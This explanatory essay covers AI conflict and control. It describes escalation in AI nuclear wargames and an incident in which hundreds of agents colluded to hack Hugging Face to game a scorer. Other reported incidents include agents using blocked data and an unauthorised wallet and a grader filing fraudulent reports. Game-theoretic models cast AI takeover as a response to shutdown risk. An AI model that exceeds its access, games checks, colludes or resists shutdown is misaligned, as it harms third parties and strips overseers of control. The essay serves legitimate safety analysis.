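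Earlier studies had similar results, according to Payne. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

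That comparison is useful because no people played Payne's game. But human players might be quicker to launch nuclear weapons in a game than real leaders would be, since nobody dies. All these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, which may behave differently.

Payne's games show that AI systems can fail to settle a conflict even when both sides would suffer in a nuclear war. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the games are a poor test of whether AI systems could reach a deal that benefited both sides.

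### Why delegation could make conflicts faster and harder to stop

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two AI systems took ten seconds over each turn, a crisis of that length would end in less than three minutes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers alone lasted 43 hours.

This speed adds to the pressure to stop waiting for human approval. If approval takes ten minutes, a rival that doesn't wait for it can make 60 moves in that time.

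Payne cites research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if a machine would carry it out, because leaders would have less chance to change their minds. That could deter an attack, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct. In some of Payne's games, an accident replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Human leaders in that position might telephone each other and agree to wait, but automated systems could do so only if their designers had planned for it.

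Stock exchanges have a partial solution. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Circuit breakers work because an exchange can stop all the traders at once. No authority can stop rival states in the same way, so they would have to agree on a common rule before a crisis began.

### How 700 agents joined an attack

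In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with a piece of software to break into. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model.

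Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

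The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the effort did not improve their scores.

The agents organised themselves without human direction. They shared more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and developed rules for asking one another to wait. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. But the agents also ignored requests to pause and sometimes ruined each other's work, so they were not acting as one.

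METR saw no sign of free-riding among the agents, whereas human groups often struggle because each member would prefer to let the others do the work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. Many of these volunteers had less to lose because they thought they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

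Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part. One agent suggested emailing the owner of some data to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulation, yet the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

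None of the agents alerted a human. METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

People who plan a crime together have more reason to fear that one of them will report it than copies of one AI model do. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in 1,000. Copies of one model are not independent, because whatever stops one from reporting will probably stop the others too. Even a large group of AI systems may therefore not include one that would warn people, if they are all copies of the same model.

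The attack ended without the agents choosing to abandon it. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

Persistence explains much of the agents' behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

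Training had probably made this worse. According to OpenAI, complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who proposed the "Scientist AI" described in the previous section, explained how this can happen. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

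Agents helped one another even to their own disadvantage, which persistence alone doesn't explain. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it thinks this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. The agents also took instructions from one another too readily. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead within six minutes, and the first treated the order as permission.

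The agents therefore acquired aims that OpenAI had not given them. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might help the group. If having a goal only means behaving in ways that reliably serve it, as in Dennett's account, helping the group had become one of their goals. But there is little evidence that they wanted to escape human control for its own sake. They often planned to fool the automated scorer, and about 7% of the records contained small tests of a way to falsify what an agent had done, but they very rarely wrote about hiding from people.

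METR could have missed such plans because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents may have been imitating fiction and internet forums when they called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and when one asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. These words are therefore weak evidence of how the agents regarded themselves. But the agents also broke into a real company, which a system only imitating a story about hackers would not have done.

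The test also contributed, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, and switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. In later experiments, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. However, if a model had misbehaved in one run out of ten before that reduction, it could still misbehave 1,000 times in a million runs.

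The break-in shows that hundreds of copies of a model can act together against their developer's wishes without a human leader. AI systems from different companies may not do the same, because the agents in the break-in came from one developer and had similar tasks, so an agent that helped another often helped itself too.

### OpenAI's other cases

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the company often did not discover or disclose them until months later.

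One AI agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had blocked its request. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it continued. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task. Its reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

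Both agents were trying to finish an assigned task, so over-persistence is again the simplest explanation. They also noticed the problem and then made excuses for disregarding it, much as people do. They may have learned to do this from human writing, or because training rewarded it.

The behavior of a different internal model further supports this explanation. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to thezvi, it also treated the limits of its test environment as obstacles to overcome. OpenAI suspended access to the model until it strengthened the safeguards.

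One case sounds more like rebellion. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes it as an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". But such a phrase could come from the many stories about rebellious machines in a model's training text, so by itself it is weak evidence of what the agent would do with more freedom. An agent that kept resisting control after finishing its task would be stronger evidence.

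Most of the cases that Forlini describes in detail involve a single agent, so they provide less evidence about collective action than the Hugging Face attack does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a shared message board in a separate incident, so the attack on Hugging Face was not the only time they had found an unauthorised way to communicate.

Another case raises doubts about using AI to supervise AI. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. A dishonest grader can do damage even without colluding with the models it grades, because it may reward the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Nothing in Forlini's account suggests that this grader was protecting the other models.

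These problems also occur outside OpenAI and outside artificial tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports. A company that publishes more detail will have more incidents on the list, so this doesn't mean Anthropic's models behave worse.

Nobody can calculate from these lists how often agents misbehave, because companies do not publish how many times agents behaved well in similar situations. Companies also choose most of what they disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's incidents.

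OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, which may help show which explanation is right. If over-persistence is the main cause, this training should prevent most such incidents, including those in which agents work together. If agents that have learned to stop still seek access they don't need or help one another avoid human control, it will be much harder to argue that they are only trying to finish their work.

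## Would humans and AI systems fight or bargain?

If some future AI systems do count as parties to a conflict, with roughly human abilities and goals that differ from people's, that alone would not make them fight people. Like two states, the two sides should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines what could stop them from reaching such a settlement or keeping to it.

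AI systems could wage war without a government of their own. Goldstein thinks they could begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool their money and organise forces to protect one another. They might also rebel inside a weak state, as mistreated ethnic groups have done.

### Why a settlement might fail

No settlement is possible if both sides are too optimistic about winning. In Goldstein's example, war destroys 20% of the resources in dispute and the winner takes the rest. If each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects to get 52% of the original resources by fighting, and no division can give both of them that much.

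States can judge each other's strength by counting tanks and studying past wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI. Goldstein points out that a model's test scores do not translate into a chance of victory. Developers cannot reliably read a model's plans from its inner workings, and it may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. This uncertainty would do more harm if it affected the two sides' estimates differently. That could happen because AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and people who think of AI as an obedient tool may never consider that it could win. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

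Power could shift faster between humans and AI systems than it does between states. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917. An AI system might become much stronger within months if developers gave it more computing power or if it helped to improve itself. This would create the commitment problem described earlier and give people a reason to attack first.

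Some concessions would shift power between the two sides. An AI that agreed to let people keep an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it.

Even during a war, both sides might want to limit the damage. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often do this without talking, by settling on a focal point, an option so obvious that each expects the other to choose it. A river can serve as a stopping line, and "no nuclear weapons" is a clearer limit than "only a few". In Goldstein's version of the problem, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war if it thinks the other is at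 least 50% likely to do the same.

States can often reach that level of trust because they have similar things to lose. Each can spare the other's cities in the hope that the other will do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI abilities and a cap on how fast those abilities grow. To create focal points, people could publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy in retaliation for an attack on that city, or they could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also help AI systems organise as a state, which Goldstein elsewhere wants to make harder.

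### How fear of shutdown could lead to an attack

Totschnig (2023) argued in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had neglected the possibility that an AI might attack people because it had come to see them as a threat to its existence. Saklakov (2026) worked out in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* when that motive would be strong enough to lead to an attack.

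In the model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. People shut it down with probability *p* in each period. The AI can instead take over at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. It values each period's reward at γ (gamma) times the reward of the period before. Its two options are worth:

- Cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- Taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore attacks if a takeover costs it less than 48.75. Other chances of shutdown give these results:

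| Chance of shutdown per period | The AI attacks if a takeover costs less than |
|---|---|
| **0%** | Never attacks |
| **0.1%** | 8.0 |
| **1%** | 48.75 |
| **10%** | 89.8 |

If a takeover reduces the AI's payoff by 20, the AI cooperates when the chance of shutdown is 0.1% and attacks when it is 1%. If people came to suspect that the AI would attack, and so became more willing to switch it off, they could give it a reason to attack.

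Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and striking first. Peace is an equilibrium if the AI would lose by attacking, but not if it would lose nothing, because people would then expect an attack and try to prevent it. Saklakov argues that fear alone could still start a conflict, since people might wrongly suspect an AI that would lose by attacking and strike first.

That last argument is informal. The model's theorem assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, so people would have no reason to fear a peaceful AI. If the AI would never resist, people who attacked it by mistake would lose a useful system but would not start a war. The dangerous case is an AI that prefers peace but would defend itself. Each side might then attack only because it expected the other to.

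Saklakov also assumes one AI, one human authority and a takeover that always succeeds. If a takeover worked only half the time and failure meant shutdown, the AI in the 1% example could expect at most 49.5 from trying. It would do better to cooperate, even if the attempt itself consumed no resources. Imperfect human defences could therefore be enough to deter a takeover attempt.

### A game in which both sides strike first

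In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it, with the support of the courts and police. Even a system that shares some of its developer's goals may be replaced, because the developer would rather have one that shares 80% of them than one that shares 40%. The developer benefits from the replacement, while everyone else shares the risk that the old system will fight back.

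In their game, a human "attack" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack means permanently removing people's power to interfere. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for this result.

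The threat of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. People could still make the AI work for them if they treated it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. From the winner's payoff, they would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting and keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. They could do both with a payoff of 5,000, but not with 3,999. People would also lose whatever the AI gained from such a right, so it would have reason to doubt that they would respect the right for long.

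### How trade is meant to make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. An AI could then trade people a vaccine design for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce thousands of small trades like this, but a contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

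In the model, each honest trade gives both sides 3, and an attack ends all trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force:

| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. How much trust the two sides need depends on how valuable trade will be. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, each should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000 to each, a one-in-six chance that the other will trade is enough.

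The two sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later trades, and write that doing so would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if both sides value each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to each, and either would still gain by attacking if the other stayed peaceful.

Some evidence suggests that trade between people promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

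A highly capable AI might trade with people even if it could do everything better than they could. Salib and Goldstein compare such an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by paying a slower accountant $300, because her own half-hour is worth $500. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if the AI was short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to keep the energy for itself than to trade.

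### Would rights give AI systems too much power?

An AI that can own property can become rich, and it could use its wealth to buy chips, weapons and political influence. It could trade peacefully at first and attack once it was strong enough to win easily.

Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but think rights are more likely to reduce the danger. In their view, people could still control weak AI systems that had rights, and overwhelmingly strong systems would attack with or without rights. For systems between those extremes, their model predicts war if the systems have no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

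The rights would also come with duties. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, invest in weapons or political influence, or hide how it used its computing power. Courts could fine it for breaking these rules because it would have property to lose. It would have no right to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. People could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if the AI attacked. Losing that production would probably hurt the AI more than it hurt people.

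This answer depends heavily on the claim that war is nearly certain without rights. Suppose people would lose half of all wars against AI systems without rights, and every war against systems that had used their rights to grow stronger. If war is certain without rights, granting them makes people safer as long as it cuts the chance of war below 50%. If the chance is 20% without rights, granting them has to cut it below 10%. Someone who thinks developers can keep AI systems under control therefore has a good reason to refuse them rights.

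Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. People could force a weak AI to work for them, so sharing the gains with it would be a convincing sign that they meant to cooperate. If the policy failed, Salib and Goldstein expect that a frightening attack would unite people in favour of withdrawing the rights. But an AI has less reason to rely on rights that are easier to withdraw. And if an AI had become rich, its business partners might oppose withdrawing its rights.

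### What happens when AI no longer needs people?

Peace might not protect people's interests. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines whether people would remain better off than they were before AI. "Mutualism" is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. For people, that could be less than they have now, because a powerful AI might seize land and energy or outbid people for them.

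In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20% of them to live as well as before. An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only to keep benefiting from their work, institutions and infrastructure. If it could produce 70% of its output without these, it would give up at most 30% of the resources, so both sides could gain. If it could produce 90% without these, it would give up at most 10%, and people would be worse off than before AI. Greater capability changes these limits only if it makes the AI less dependent on people.

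People could get more by threatening to damage the AI. If they could destroy 15% of its possible output, the AI that was 90% independent would give up as much as 25% of the resources to avoid a fight. But if it became ten times as productive, the same damage would destroy only 1.5% of its output, and it would give up at most 11.5%.

This weakens the argument from the lawyer and her accountant. People's work would have to be worth more to an AI than the resources they need, so being useful is not enough. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although they could still pull a plough. People would also undercut one another if the AI could buy the same work from several groups. Most of the gains would then go to whoever controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

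Once an AI no longer needs people and they cannot threaten it, what they get depends on how much it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power divides resources by weighing its own goal against people's wellbeing. In an example where people need 20% of the resources, an AI with a capability of 10 would have to give their wellbeing 84% of the weight to leave them enough, and an AI with a capability of 100 would have to give it 98%. These percentages depend on the units, but if the AI's goals are insatiable, the required weight approaches 100% as capability grows. It could level off if the AI could fully achieve its goals, or if people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's.

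Competition among AI systems could eliminate those that care about people. Mohseni assumes that systems which keep more resources for themselves spread faster. If caring systems leave 20% of their resources to people, selfish ones will spread faster unless monitors take away at least 20% of theirs on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 30% of each one's resources, they take an average of 15%, which is too little to stop them.

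Mohseni does not prove that AI will stop needing people, and new jobs for people might keep appearing. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking their resources, but an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too.

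Mohseni and the supporters of AI rights disagree less than it seems. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, and accept that rights would stop protecting people once they had nothing useful to offer. Both think it could take a very long time to reach that point. In Mohseni's model, trade stops protecting people earlier, when their work is still useful but no longer worth enough to maintain their standard of living. AI rights might still allow more time for alignment research. Mohseni recommends using that time to bind AI systems to future terms, while people can still stop AI development.

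### What if people misread an AI's interests?

None of these models requires AI to be conscious. Salib and Goldstein assume only that an AI's behaviour responds to incentives, and Mohseni, like Dennett, says a system has certain preferences if those preferences describe what it reliably does. But to reach a peaceful bargain, an AI still has to compare distant outcomes, understand what people are offering and expect them to keep their word. Gaining the right to own property would not change the behaviour of a system that only repeats habits.

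An AI also responds to the incentives it thinks it has, and it may be mistaken about them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scoring program that did not check what they thought it checked. People could offer such agents a very good bargain and still suffer an attack that did not benefit the agents.

People can also misjudge whether an AI will attack. In Saklakov's 1% example, the AI attacks if the cost to it of a takeover is below 48.75. If people estimate that cost at 60 when it is really 40, they will trust an AI that is about to attack, and if they make the opposite mistake, they will shut down an AI that would have cooperated. Saklakov warns that calculating an AI's incentives could be impossibly slow for complex systems. The mathematical results behind this warning mostly concern the hardest cases, so some real systems may be easier to check.

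Asking an AI what it wants may not help, because its answer could come from its instructions. In the AI race game described earlier, changing the description of an executive's attitude to risk greatly changed how the models played. An AI might also hide its abilities. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any highly capable AI, both friendly and hostile systems can gain by appearing weaker. Catching an AI doing this would therefore not prove that it was hostile.

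Granting rights to an AI without stable goals of its own would not make people safer, since it would have no lasting interest in protecting its property. Whoever wrote its instructions would control that property, and a company could use the AI to run risky businesses while shielding the company's own money from lawsuits. Treating an AI with lasting goals as a mere tool could be worse, because people would see no reason to offer it a bargain, and it might conclude that attacking was the only way to achieve its goals.
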